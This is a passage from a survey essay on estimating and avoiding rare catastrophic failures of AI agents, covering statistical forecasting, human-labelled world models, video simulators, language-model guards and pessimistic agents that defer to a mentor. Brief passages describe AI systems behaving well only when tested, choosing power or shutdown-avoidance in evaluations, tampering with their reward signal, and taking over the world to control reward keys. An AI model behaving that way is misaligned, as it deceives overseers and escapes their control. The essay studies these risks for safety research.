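Testers could do something similar for a recombined hazard. They could record speed and grip on 1,000 drives, pair each speed with each grip measurement, and count how many of the million pairs would have left the car unable to stop in time. The count could be above zero even if no real drive combined high speed with poor grip. But the resulting estimate would be accurate only if speed and grip were independent. It would be too high for cautious drivers, who slow down on ice, and too low if the iciest roads were also steep ones where cars pick up speed.

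In Wu and Hilton's tests, this method was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. They gave each estimate a penalty of r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so they first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice.

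Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this score with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also adapted multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, to the internal states of language models. For example, a tester could take 1,000 states, keep the 100 closest to producing the token, make variations of these until there are 1,000 again, and repeat. If the token appears after six rounds, its probability is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

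The variations have to be as realistic as the original states, which Parulekar and Liu can ensure only approximately. When the score treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better than combining parts in two of three models and nearly tied in the third. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, combining parts could do better, because its errors were mostly overestimates. Underestimating the chance of a catastrophe is usually worse than overestimating it, so combining parts may be the better choice even though it is less accurate.

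### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting only failures ignores how close the other tests came to failing. Suppose a car completes 1,000 drives without a crash, and a tester records the hardest braking required on each. One drive in 10 required at least 4 m/s², one in 100 at least 5, and one in 1,000 at least 6, so drives become ten times rarer with each additional 1 m/s². If the brakes can manage 8 m/s² and the pattern continues, about one drive in 100,000 will require more than that and end in a crash. The rule of three would only give an upper limit of 300 in 100,000.

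Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect such patterns. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three types of distribution. For the Gumbel type, the logarithm of the share of tests scoring above a threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. For the other two types, the relationship is curved, so an estimate that assumes a straight line can be badly wrong.

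Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to forecast failures that appear only when a model receives far more requests than its developers tested. For each test request, they found the probability p that the model would respond in a certain harmful way and converted it into the score

ψ = −log(−log p).

They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests above it. Suppose one request in 100 has a p of at least one in a million (ψ = −2.6), and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1% (ψ = −1.5). The score rises by 1.1 each time requests become ten times rarer, so one request in 10,000 should reach a score of −0.4, or a p of about 22%. A model could therefore look safe in a test of 1,000 requests but fail about one time in five on the worst request in 10,000.

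Jones and colleagues extrapolated across up to three orders of magnitude, for instance using between 100 and 1,000 test requests to make forecasts for as many as 90,000. They compared their line with a simpler method that assumes all the scores follow a bell curve. The table shows results for requests for dangerous information. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

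| Forecast | Straight line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among all requests, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest p, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of requests above a chosen p, average error | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7, so the other forecasts must have been off by several orders of magnitude on average. Most of these tests used one fixed sentence as the harmful response, because calculating its probability takes little computation. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to gain power or avoid being shut down in multiple-choice questions, with different instructions about its role. When no test instruction made the harmful choice more likely than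 not, the forecast of its highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve.

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their own estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. Using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted the worst risks among the other 70%. The test was fairly easy because it required little extrapolation and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups.

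### The probability of a new kind of event

The forecasts from near misses concern one kind of failure, which someone has to choose. Good–Turing estimation instead gives the total probability of every kind of event that has not yet occurred, without identifying any of them. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If n events include N₁ kinds that occurred exactly once, the probability that the next event will be of a new kind is about

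N₁/n.

Suppose a fleet of cars records 1,000 unusual events, and 40 of them, such as a sofa on the road or a loose horse, are the only examples of their kind. The chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is about 4%. This is because an event picked at random from the 1,000 has a 4% chance of being of a different kind from the other 999, and the next event should have about the same chance of being of a different kind from the first 1,000.

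The estimate counts harmless and lethal surprises together, so it can't show how much of the 4% is dangerous. It is also insensitive to very rare kinds of event. A hazard that makes up one in a million unusual events has a 99.9% chance of being absent from the 1,000 recorded ones, in which case the estimate is the same as if the hazard didn't exist.

The estimate also depends on how analysts sort events into kinds. If they treat every puddle of a different depth as a separate kind, nearly every event is the only one of its kind and the estimate approaches 100%. If they group all obstacles together, the estimate may fall to zero. Someone therefore has to know which differences matter, as with a detector of unfamiliar situations.

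### Different causes and different conditions

In the braking example, suppose that every near miss happened because the vehicle in front slowed down suddenly, but that on one drive in 2,000, a low sun blinds the cameras at a junction and the car crashes without braking. There is a 61% chance that 1,000 test drives include no such drive. In that case, the braking records form the same straight line as before and lead to a forecast of one crash in 100,000 drives, when the true rate is about 50 times as high. Recording more hard stops behind other vehicles would not correct the forecast, because those stops are unrelated to the sun.

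Importance sampling would miss these crashes if the simulator didn't include glare. Combining recorded speeds with recorded measurements of grip would miss them too. Good–Turing estimation might assign some probability to a new kind of event but could not connect it with a crash. The rule of three makes no assumption about causes, and its upper limit of 0.3% is still correct, since the true rate is about 0.05%. However, it could not have distinguished this car from one that crashes six times as often.

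*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) studied this problem in a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal. About 0.15% of layouts contain many traps, and the rest contain none. A test set of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including no traps, while 1,920 layouts in use have a 94% chance of including some. When the test set has no traps, a straight line through its scores describes only how the agent behaves without them, so the forecast is too low.

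The same error occurred with real users' requests. For all eleven models tested, forecasts using prompts marked as toxic underestimated the highest probability that the model would begin its answer with an offensive word.

To remedy this, they changed the system instead of the forecasting method, training the agent so that a forecast from a few layouts would match its worst results on many. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 in the grid, and by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret. But the training layouts included the traps, and training can't make a hazard's consequences easier to forecast if nobody has thought of that hazard.

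Even the rule of three can fail when conditions change. Waymo notes that the cities where it operates have no appreciable snowfall, so its record can't set a limit on the crash rate in a snowy city. In the braking example, if ice reduced the strongest possible braking from 8 to 2 m/s² and the car drove as before, it would crash on more than one drive in ten, because one drive in ten requires braking of at least 4 m/s². An engineer could predict this from the existing records, but would need causal knowledge of how ice affects braking, which the statistical method doesn't use.

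Importance sampling can correct for a change in how often known conditions occur by using the new p(x), provided nothing else changes. But even small changes can matter a lot for rare events. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that test and deployment conditions can be almost identical by standard measures while their worst scores differ by any amount, if the deployment is large enough. In the password game, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack raised the squared forecast error from 3.1 to 13.8.

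An AI system could also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophe over a distribution of inputs wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the system might encounter in use. Testers wouldn't have to guess which input triggers the bad behaviour, but they would need accurate estimates of extremely small probabilities. They would also have to define the catastrophe strictly enough that the system could not cause it by accident.

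## Borrowing experience from people and from large datasets

Statistical estimates work best when testers already know which hazards to include. An agent's designers may not know them all, but other people often know the ones they miss. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a person can learn about tigers from a book, and researchers have since tried several ways to give agents this kind of knowledge. Some have a person judge behaviour generated by a model, some train video models on huge collections of recordings, and some ask language models what an action might lead to.

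### Labelling imagined mistakes

Earlier methods for training agents on human feedback asked a person to judge what the agent had actually done. The agent therefore had to enter a dangerous state before anyone could mark it as dangerous. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, reversed the order. In their method, ReQueST, a person labels behaviour that a model has invented, and the agent starts acting only afterwards. It has three stages:

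1. A program explores the environment at random, and a world model learns from the recordings.
2. The system uses the world model to invent short episodes. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels. This continues until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
3. The agent plans inside the world model and takes the actions with the highest predicted reward.

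Random episodes would mostly show ordinary behaviour, so ReQueST searches for episodes worth labelling. It looks for episodes on which the networks' predictions differ, and for ones unlike any already labelled. It also looks for episodes with the highest predicted reward, because some will be bad behaviour that the networks wrongly score as good, and for those with the lowest, which add dangerous behaviour to the data. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) shows an example of this last kind from a car-racing game, in which the imagined car leaves the road as quickly as it can.

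Each search looks for the episode τ with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures what the search is after (such as disagreement), p is the probability that the world model gives to the episode, and λ sets how much realism counts. Suppose a normal lap has J = 1 and log p = −2, while a crash has J = 6 and log p = −10. With λ = 0.5, the crash scores 1 and the lap scores 0, so the person gets to label the crash. With λ = 1, the crash scores −4 and the lap −1, and the crash never comes up.

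Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that always gave the correct label. In one task, the agent had to reach a goal on a square map and avoid a trap. During training it started near the goal, in the corner opposite the trap, so agents that learned from their own behaviour never found out about the trap. In the test it started near the trap, and these agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

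This success depended on a good deal of outside knowledge. The simulated user knew exactly where the trap was. Reddy and colleagues also designed the task so that the search would succeed only with a very low λ, which let it place the point anywhere on the map, whether or not the world model predicted that the point could get there. In the racing game, where each state is an image, a high λ worked best because people find impossible images hard to interpret, but a search that has to stay realistic can show a person only the dangers that the world model can depict.

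The world model in these tests had learned from random exploration, which may lead the agent into unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues point out that data from one round of exploration can be reused for many later tasks, and that safe demonstrations by experts could replace the exploration.

### A test with real people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, borrowed experience from human workers in a simulated 3D arena. The agent had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge. Twenty workers spent 160 hours in total steering it, told to explore thoroughly but never fall. A world model learned from their 15,000 recordings to predict the agent's camera view.

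Labelling took only another 10 hours. For each of 700 imagined clips, a worker drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the lowest value as soon as the agent came too close to the edge.

The finished agent collected two of the three apples on average. A standard model-free agent collected all three, but fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Across arenas of different sizes, ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, and all of its falls were mistakes by the workers who made the recordings.

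Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the world model, collected new labels and built the agent again. The new agent was about as safe as the earlier one. This result is directly relevant to the circularity, because the agent learned to avoid falling even though the world model had no example of a fall.

The method probably worked because the agent can be seen nearing the edge before it falls. The workers gave the lowest score to being near the edge, so the world model only had to depict the edge getting closer, which safe recordings show many times. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that some harms have no such visible lead-up. If a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, there are almost no intermediate states between the cup being safe and being broken. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the world model generalises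 to porcelain ones.

A person can also judge only what the world model shows. In this experiment, apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Workers were instructed to give a very blurred clip a score of 0, the same as a view with no apples, so where the world model broke down, the agent learned a neutral score instead of a warning. A clear but false picture would be worse. Seo and colleagues' world model showed a car driving into a forbidden rectangle and reappearing safely outside it, and a person watching that clip would have had little reason to mark it unsafe.

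People must also be able to recognise the harm. In a second version of the arena, the agent received its reward through the distance between two red blocks, so it could earn a permanently high reward by pushing them apart. The model-free agent learned to do this and barely attempted the task. Only the ReQueST agent collected apples, because the workers had been told to give the lowest score to any approach to a red block. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems may tamper in ways that humans cannot recognise.

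### Video models trained on other people's recordings

The 160 hours of exploration covered one small arena. A world model for a city or a kitchen would need far more, so developers now often start with a model already trained on a large collection of videos and adapt it to their own machine.

The model that Waymo announced in February 2026 is a striking example. Besides the tornado, the elephant and the flooded street, its demonstrations include a drive out of a raging fire, a tropical city under snow and a pedestrian in a T-rex costume. Engineers can generate such scenes by describing them in words. The underlying Genie 3 model learned from ordinary video, but Waymo's model also generates lidar data that matches the camera images. It can also turn a holiday dashcam clip into a simulated drive.

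The announcement doesn't report how accurate the simulations of these events are. Accuracy would be hard to measure, because checking a simulated tornado requires a recording of a real one from the same sensors, and Waymo's cars have never encountered a tornado. How much this matters depends on the test. Convincing images may be enough to test whether the car turns away from a fire, but not whether it can cross a flood.

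Google DeepMind's robotics team did measure accuracy, though for much milder events. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), they adapted Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras will show if the robot makes a given series of movements. A robot policy can then act inside the video, with each predicted image serving as its next observation. The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials across eight versions of a policy and five tasks.

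To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers edited the first image of an episode and then set up the same scene on a real table. For one policy, the video model correctly predicted that an extra soft toy on the table would reduce the success rate least, a different background would reduce it more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up would reduce it most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, but across only four kinds of change. The predicted rates were consistently too low. A developer can therefore use the model to identify which change is worst, but not to decide whether a robot is reliable enough.

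The team also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. A language model proposed scenes that contained a hazard and a slightly ambiguous request, and the policy carried out the requests in simulated video. When asked to quickly grab a red block near a person's hand, the robot touched the hand. When asked to close a laptop, it left a pair of scissors inside, which could have broken the screen. The robot did the same things when the team rebuilt these scenes with real props. Majumdar and colleagues' earlier image-editing method could not have shown this, because it examined only the first image of each episode and not what the robot did next.

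These examples don't show how many dangerous behaviours the video model would miss or invent. The episodes lasted eight seconds, people had to score them, and the model still struggled when the robot touched small objects. In one clip, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

### Imagining failures after training on successes

In the Skittles experiment, Nakamura and colleagues concluded that a world model needs some unsafe recordings. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, provide some evidence that a pretrained model does not need them in the final stage of training. They pretrained their model, Prophet, on a mixture of robot datasets with more than 31 million sampled trajectories, then adapted it to another dataset, BRIDGE, using only successful demonstrations. When they gave it poor actions, it generated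 plausible failures, such as a gripper that stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching it.

The earlier training data may well have contained failures, so this does not show that a model can predict a kind of failure it has no examples of. Missed grasps are also easy to predict, because a gripper moves in much the same way whether it closes on empty air or on a carrot. The model only has to follow the commanded movement and leave the carrot where it is. A model could not learn from successful grasps alone that a dropped glass will shatter.

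Zhang and colleagues found that many models do not follow the commanded movement even that closely. In one comparison, a competing model generated a sharp video in which the robot failed to close a drawer, although the real robot had closed it with the same actions. Standard measures of image quality hardly distinguished this video from Prophet's correct one, but a measure that compared the motion in the generated and real videos separated them clearly. That measure also predicted how much a robot policy would improve by practising inside a given world model, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Anyone who uses video to foresee harm should therefore check its motion as well as its appearance.

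Practice inside Prophet did improve performance on a real robot arm. Three policies practised four tasks in generated video, and a model that takes images and text as input classified each attempt as a success or failure. The policies' average success rates on the real arm rose from 36% to 60%, 52% to 82% and 35% to 63%.

Borrowed recordings can also teach a model patterns that don't apply to the agent. People recording demonstrations for the real arm occasionally moved an object during an attempt, and Prophet learned to sometimes predict similar adjustments in its videos. Zhang and colleagues present this as a sign that the model learned faithfully, but it is a weakness for predicting harm. A model that has learned from supervised robots may predict that someone will correct a mistake when nobody is there to help.

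### Asking language models what will happen

People have written down much of what they know about danger, and language models are trained on a great deal of that text. Developers have begun to use these models as world models for agents that operate computers and phones. *SafePred* (2026) describes a guard that predicts the short-term and long-term risks of an agent's next action before the agent carries it out. *SeerGuard* (2026) describes a similar guard for phones that also screens the user's instruction. An analysis of failures in *SafePred* found that such a guard is limited by the model's reasoning and by the written safety policy it applies, which draws on people's knowledge of harm.

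Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested how good these predictions are. They gave seven language models recordings of agents doing office-style computer tasks and simulated household tasks, and asked whether the next action, or one several actions later, would break a safety rule. Overall accuracy was often fairly high, but the models missed many of the risky actions. This can happen when risky actions are uncommon. If 5 actions in 100 are risky and a model flags only one of them, with no false alarms, it misses the other four but is still 96% accurate.

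Several models caught far fewer risks that lay more than one action ahead, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed. To predict a later risk, a model has to work out what the agent will do in the meantime and what will follow from it. This is a serious limitation because an agent needs a world model least for foreseeing near-term risks.

Zhao and colleagues then paired four agents with a predictor. In one arrangement the agent could choose whether to consult the predictor, and in another the predictor checked each action and could block it. The table gives a safety score out of 100 for the computer tasks and the percentage of household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

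| Agent's model | Computer: no predictor | Computer: optional | Computer: can block | Household: no predictor | Household: optional | Household: can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

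A predictor that could block actions made every agent safer on the computer tasks but increased token use about sixfold. On the household tasks, it clearly helped only one agent. Small differences on the household tasks mean little. GPT-5.6-Terra's result there was 5.5 points lower with an optional predictor than without one, but the agent never consulted it, so the predictions cannot have caused the drop.

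The improvement on the computer tasks did not come entirely from foresight. Zhao and colleagues altered the predictions given to the Qwen agent and measured the effect.

| What the agent received | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| The real predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results of trying each action in an isolated copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

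With reversed predictions, the agent got its best safety score but finished very little, presumably because the guard blocked most harmless actions and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. The real predictions made the agent safer with hardly any loss of completed work. But trying each action in an isolated copy of the environment, which reveals its immediate result, made the agent no safer than the language model's forecast did. The remaining violations came from later decisions, so better forecasts of single actions would probably not have prevented them.

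### Tests of common sense about injuries

Knowledge from text is especially attractive for robots because homes contain too many dangers for an engineer to list. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes how roboticists in 2009 dismissed building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into robots because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have made it possible to use rules written in English. The paper introduced ASIMOV, a large set of questions that test whether such models understand physical danger.

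*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. The researchers started from the records of about 100 American hospitals, which describe roughly half a million injuries a year. A language model turned selected reports into short scenarios, each with a possible action. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the action is to tell the grandmother. Five people answered questions about each scenario, and the researchers dropped those on which the five disagreed, leaving 319.

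The best models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) picked the most likely injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions. The best score was 74% on whether an action would remove, reduce, increase or not affect the risk, where always answering "no effect" would have scored 38%. The best score on how severe the likely injury would be after the action was 66%. An agent that has to choose between actions needs to judge their effects more than it needs to name a danger.

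The models also recognised risks less accurately in short generated videos than in text. Accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5, and by less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury, Gemini was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos, but half a second could decide whether a child about to touch a socket is hurt.

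In another test, the models were given a rule about a robot's own limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could handle safely. They broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 more such examples, and it broke the rules less often than any other model. A little extra training may therefore fix some of these weaknesses, and newer models may already do better. But this training relied on human labels marking which objects broke the rule.

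Multiple-choice questions are also easier than the problem a robot faces. The correct injury is always among the options, and being asked the question is a hint that there may be a danger. A robot in a kitchen has to notice without a prompt that something is wrong. Google DeepMind's page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* gives an example in which the company's model recognises that a child in a video is about to get an electric shock, but says that the models do this in videos "they are told to watch".

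Developers do not rely on this ability alone. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind combines reasoning about danger with lower-level systems such as collision avoidance. It compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier.

### How far borrowed experience reaches

For hazards recorded elsewhere, other people's experience largely solves the problem of missing examples. García and Fernández argued that an agent cannot avoid harm entirely without external knowledge, and hospital records, videos and human judges provide much of it. Someone still had to be harmed, but not necessarily the agent or the people around it. The remaining difficulty is getting the knowledge to the part of the system that acts, at the right moment. Waymo could simulate a flood, but its car still entered one. The agents that Zhao and colleagues tested often changed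 their plans after a warning, but the new plans were no safer.

Borrowed experience helps less with recombined hazards, although the laptop and scissors example is encouraging. Nobody had to record a robot crushing scissors in a laptop, because the video model predicted the movement and the people watching already knew that metal can crack a screen. But in that example a single movement led directly to the harm, and everything relevant was visible.

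The Cruise crash was harder to foresee because it required tracking the pedestrian through a sequence of events. Language models' forecasts get worse over several actions, and the video model's episodes end after eight seconds. A human judge might have recognised the danger at once, but only if the world model had kept the pedestrian under the car in its imagined video.

Borrowing experience from people and large datasets has not been shown to help with unprecedented hazards. A video model, a person watching the video model's clip and a language model would probably all treat a spill of the invented liquid that burns under a lidar as a harmless puddle. Their agreement would not be independent confirmation, because all three draw on the same human experience of puddles.

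None of the experiments described here tested predictions of an unprecedented hazard. Researchers could get closer by training a model only on material from before a certain date, then asking it about kinds of accident first recorded after that date.

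## Worst-case reasoning and asking for help

Learning from others' experience does little to help an agent predict an unprecedented hazard, but the agent might avoid causing one without predicting it. Some theorists have tried to prove that agents of certain designs will do this. Few of these designs could run at a useful scale today, but the proofs show which assumptions such a guarantee requires.

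### Why ordinary guarantees fail

Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. They typically prove that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero, because good performance later makes up for early mistakes. A trap is a mistake that permanently reduces the reward an agent can get, so later performance can't make up for it. Marcus Hutter pointed out in 2005 that traps make such guarantees impossible in general.

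*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version of the two-worlds proof in which one action earns a reward of 1 at every step and the other leads to a state that earns 0 forever. Any agent does badly in at least one of the two worlds.

Most theorists avoid the problem by assuming that the environment has no traps, or that it resets after each attempt. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed under these assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that, by this standard, an agent that has entered "Hell" counts as a success, because nothing it does there makes any difference.

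Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this standard can be dangerous. They considered agents that eventually act optimally from their current position in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that some neglected action has become the best one. If no course of action in the real world secures almost the maximum reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. When that event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so limited that it could not destroy itself if it tried.

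Plaut and colleagues group the assumptions that restore a guarantee into three kinds: every error is recoverable, the agent knows enough in advance to stay safe, or the agent can ask for help. Catastrophes are irrecoverable, so only the last two can apply to them.

### An agent that plans for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that asks for help when it cannot rule out the worst outcome. The agent starts with a countable list of world models, which here also predict the reward. It weights each model by its probability of being true and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

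At each step the agent collects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined weight exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. It then scores each plan by its expected reward in whichever of these models is worst for that plan, and looks for the plan with the highest score. The table gives an invented example with two plans and three models, where 0 means no further reward and 1 is the maximum.

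| | Model 1 (weight 0.70) | Model 2 (weight 0.25) | Model 3 (weight 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Plan B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

An ordinary agent would choose plan A, which has an average value of 0.68, compared with 0.545 for plan B. With β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent considers the first two models and chooses plan B, because plan B's worst-case value is 0.5 and plan A's is 0.2. With β = 0.97, it also considers the third model. Both plans are then worthless in the worst case, so the agent lets its mentor choose the action.

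The agent also defers to the mentor because pessimism alone would stop it from exploring. It picks a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own best worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent defers. For example, suppose the mentor would earn 0.8 and the agent's best worst-case value is 0.5. If the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent has a 15% chance of deferring.

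Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the long run, this agent does at least as well as its mentor and the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. For example, if heads earns 1, tails earns ½ and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. The proof doesn't limit how long these results take.

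### Why the agent respects precedent

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, for instance the release of a reactor's coolant, and let w be the initial weight of the true world model. Consider a copy of the true model that behaves identically until E happens and then gives no reward ever again. Let c be the copy's initial weight divided by w.

As long as E has not happened, the true model and the copy assign the same probability to everything the agent observes. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor at every step. Their ratio stays at c, so the agent cannot rule out the copy from past observations, no matter how many it has.

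If the copy is among the models the agent considers, any plan that starts by causing E is worth nothing in the worst case. The agent either finds a plan with a better worst case or defers to the mentor. So the agent never causes E itself while the copy stays in the set.

The models that the agent ignores have a combined weight of less than 1 − β, so it can't be ignoring the copy if the copy alone weighs more than that. This holds as long as the weight of the true model stays above (1 − β)/c. An unlucky run of observations could push the weight lower, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its initial value is at most 1/k. Putting w/k equal to (1 − β)/c gives the theorem. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

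1 − (1 − β)/(c w).

With w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, keeping the risk below 1% requires β = 0.99999. With β = 0.999, which sounds extremely cautious, the formula gives zero, so the agent has no guarantee.

The required β depends on how complicated the event is. If the initial weights halve with every extra bit needed to describe a model, an event that takes 20 bits to describe has a c of about one in a million. The same 1% risk then requires β = 0.999999999. The other factor, w, is easier to improve. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions for a while, then treating the updated weights as the initial ones. This could make w quite large, but it doesn't improve c, because the ratio never changes.

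The designers don't have to define E for the agent or give it any examples, but they do need an upper limit on how much computation it would take to recognise E. In a forum post with the same title, Cohen, writing as michaelcohen (2020), gives "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of such an event. This method comes closer than any other in the field to escaping the circularity, because it treats everything new as possibly fatal, so nobody needs to know which new things are harmful.

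Applied to E, the theorem covers only actions that cause E immediately. It can also be applied to the event of taking an action that will probably lead to E later, but recognising that event may require far more computation than recognising E.

### What the guarantee costs

The proof also applies if E is the first use of a life-saving drug, so the agent will leave that to the mentor too. Once the mentor has caused E and reward continues, the copy has made a false prediction and drops out, and the agent is free to cause E itself. The agent's range of actions can therefore grow, but only to include events the mentor has already caused.

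Some new events are unavoidable. For example, whatever the agent does at midnight on 1 January 2030 will be its first action of the decade. If the copy for that event is in the set, every plan has a worst case of zero, so the agent hands over to the mentor for one step and then carries on. A higher β brings in more complicated events, so these interruptions become more frequent. Cohen acknowledges in the post that it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident that it was safe. Rohin Shah comments below the post that the agent might end up always deferring to the mentor.

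The invented liquid that burns under a lidar illustrates this problem. In the theorem, an event must be recognisable in principle from the agent's own observations and actions. If the liquid looks exactly like water, driving through a puddle that looks like this one has happened many times before. The agent could still treat it as new because of an incidental detail, such as the puddle's exact shape and the time of day. But an agent pessimistic enough to do that would also stop at ordinary puddles.

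The theorem works better for hazards that combine familiar events in a new way. For example, moving off just after hitting a pedestrian is new even to a car that has experienced collisions and has often moved off, provided its sensors recorded enough to distinguish the situation.

The true world must also be on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption harmless by including every world that a computer program could simulate, but no computer could then update the weights. Cohen suggests approximating the agent with an adversary that searches for a simple world model that fits the past but in which the current plan does badly. The approximation might lose the guarantee, because the adversary could miss the one model that matters.

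Weaker pessimism may still be useful. Cohen imagines an agent with two theories about what determines its reward. The first is how satisfied its operators are, and the second is which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary agent that believed the second theory strongly enough would take over the world, if it could, to control the keys. A pessimistic agent that considered both theories would expect a low reward from doing so, because a takeover would make the operators unhappy, which would lower its reward under the first theory. Cohen thinks this requires a much lower β than the theorem does, but offers only an intuitive argument.

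Another way to make an agent cautious, which takes less computation, is to penalise it for behaving differently from a learned prediction of what a trusted policy would do. Developers of leading language models use a version of this penalty. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that the penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent if the prediction comes from a Bayesian model of the trusted policy.

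### Bounding the chance of harm

If designers can define the harm, an agent can use its weighted models to limit the probability of that harm without avoiding everything new. Bengio and colleagues do this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* by searching for a model of the world that is both plausible and cautious, and using its prediction to decide whether to block an action.

Such a bound can be derived from the argument about unlucky observations. If the true model starts with a weight of 0.1, there is at least a 99% chance that its weight never falls to 0.001. The agent can therefore consider every model that weighs more than 0.001 and use the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. As long as the true model's weight has stayed above 0.001, it is one of these models, so the true probability of harm is no higher than the one the agent uses.

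The models' weighted average prediction also gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm. The average includes the true model's probability multiplied by its weight, so the true probability is at most the average divided by that weight. For example, if the true model has a weight of one in 1,000 and the average probability of harm is one in 10 million, the true probability is at most one in 10,000.

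Unlike the pessimistic agent, this method can permit a new action when all the plausible models agree that it is harmless. But a long enough list of models will again include near copies of the true world in which the new action is disastrous. If those copies have enough weight to count as plausible, the agent has to block the action. If the designers shorten the list to remove them, they may also remove the true world, which would invalidate the bound. The method also needs a definition of harm, which the pessimistic agent doesn't need.

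### How often an agent has to ask

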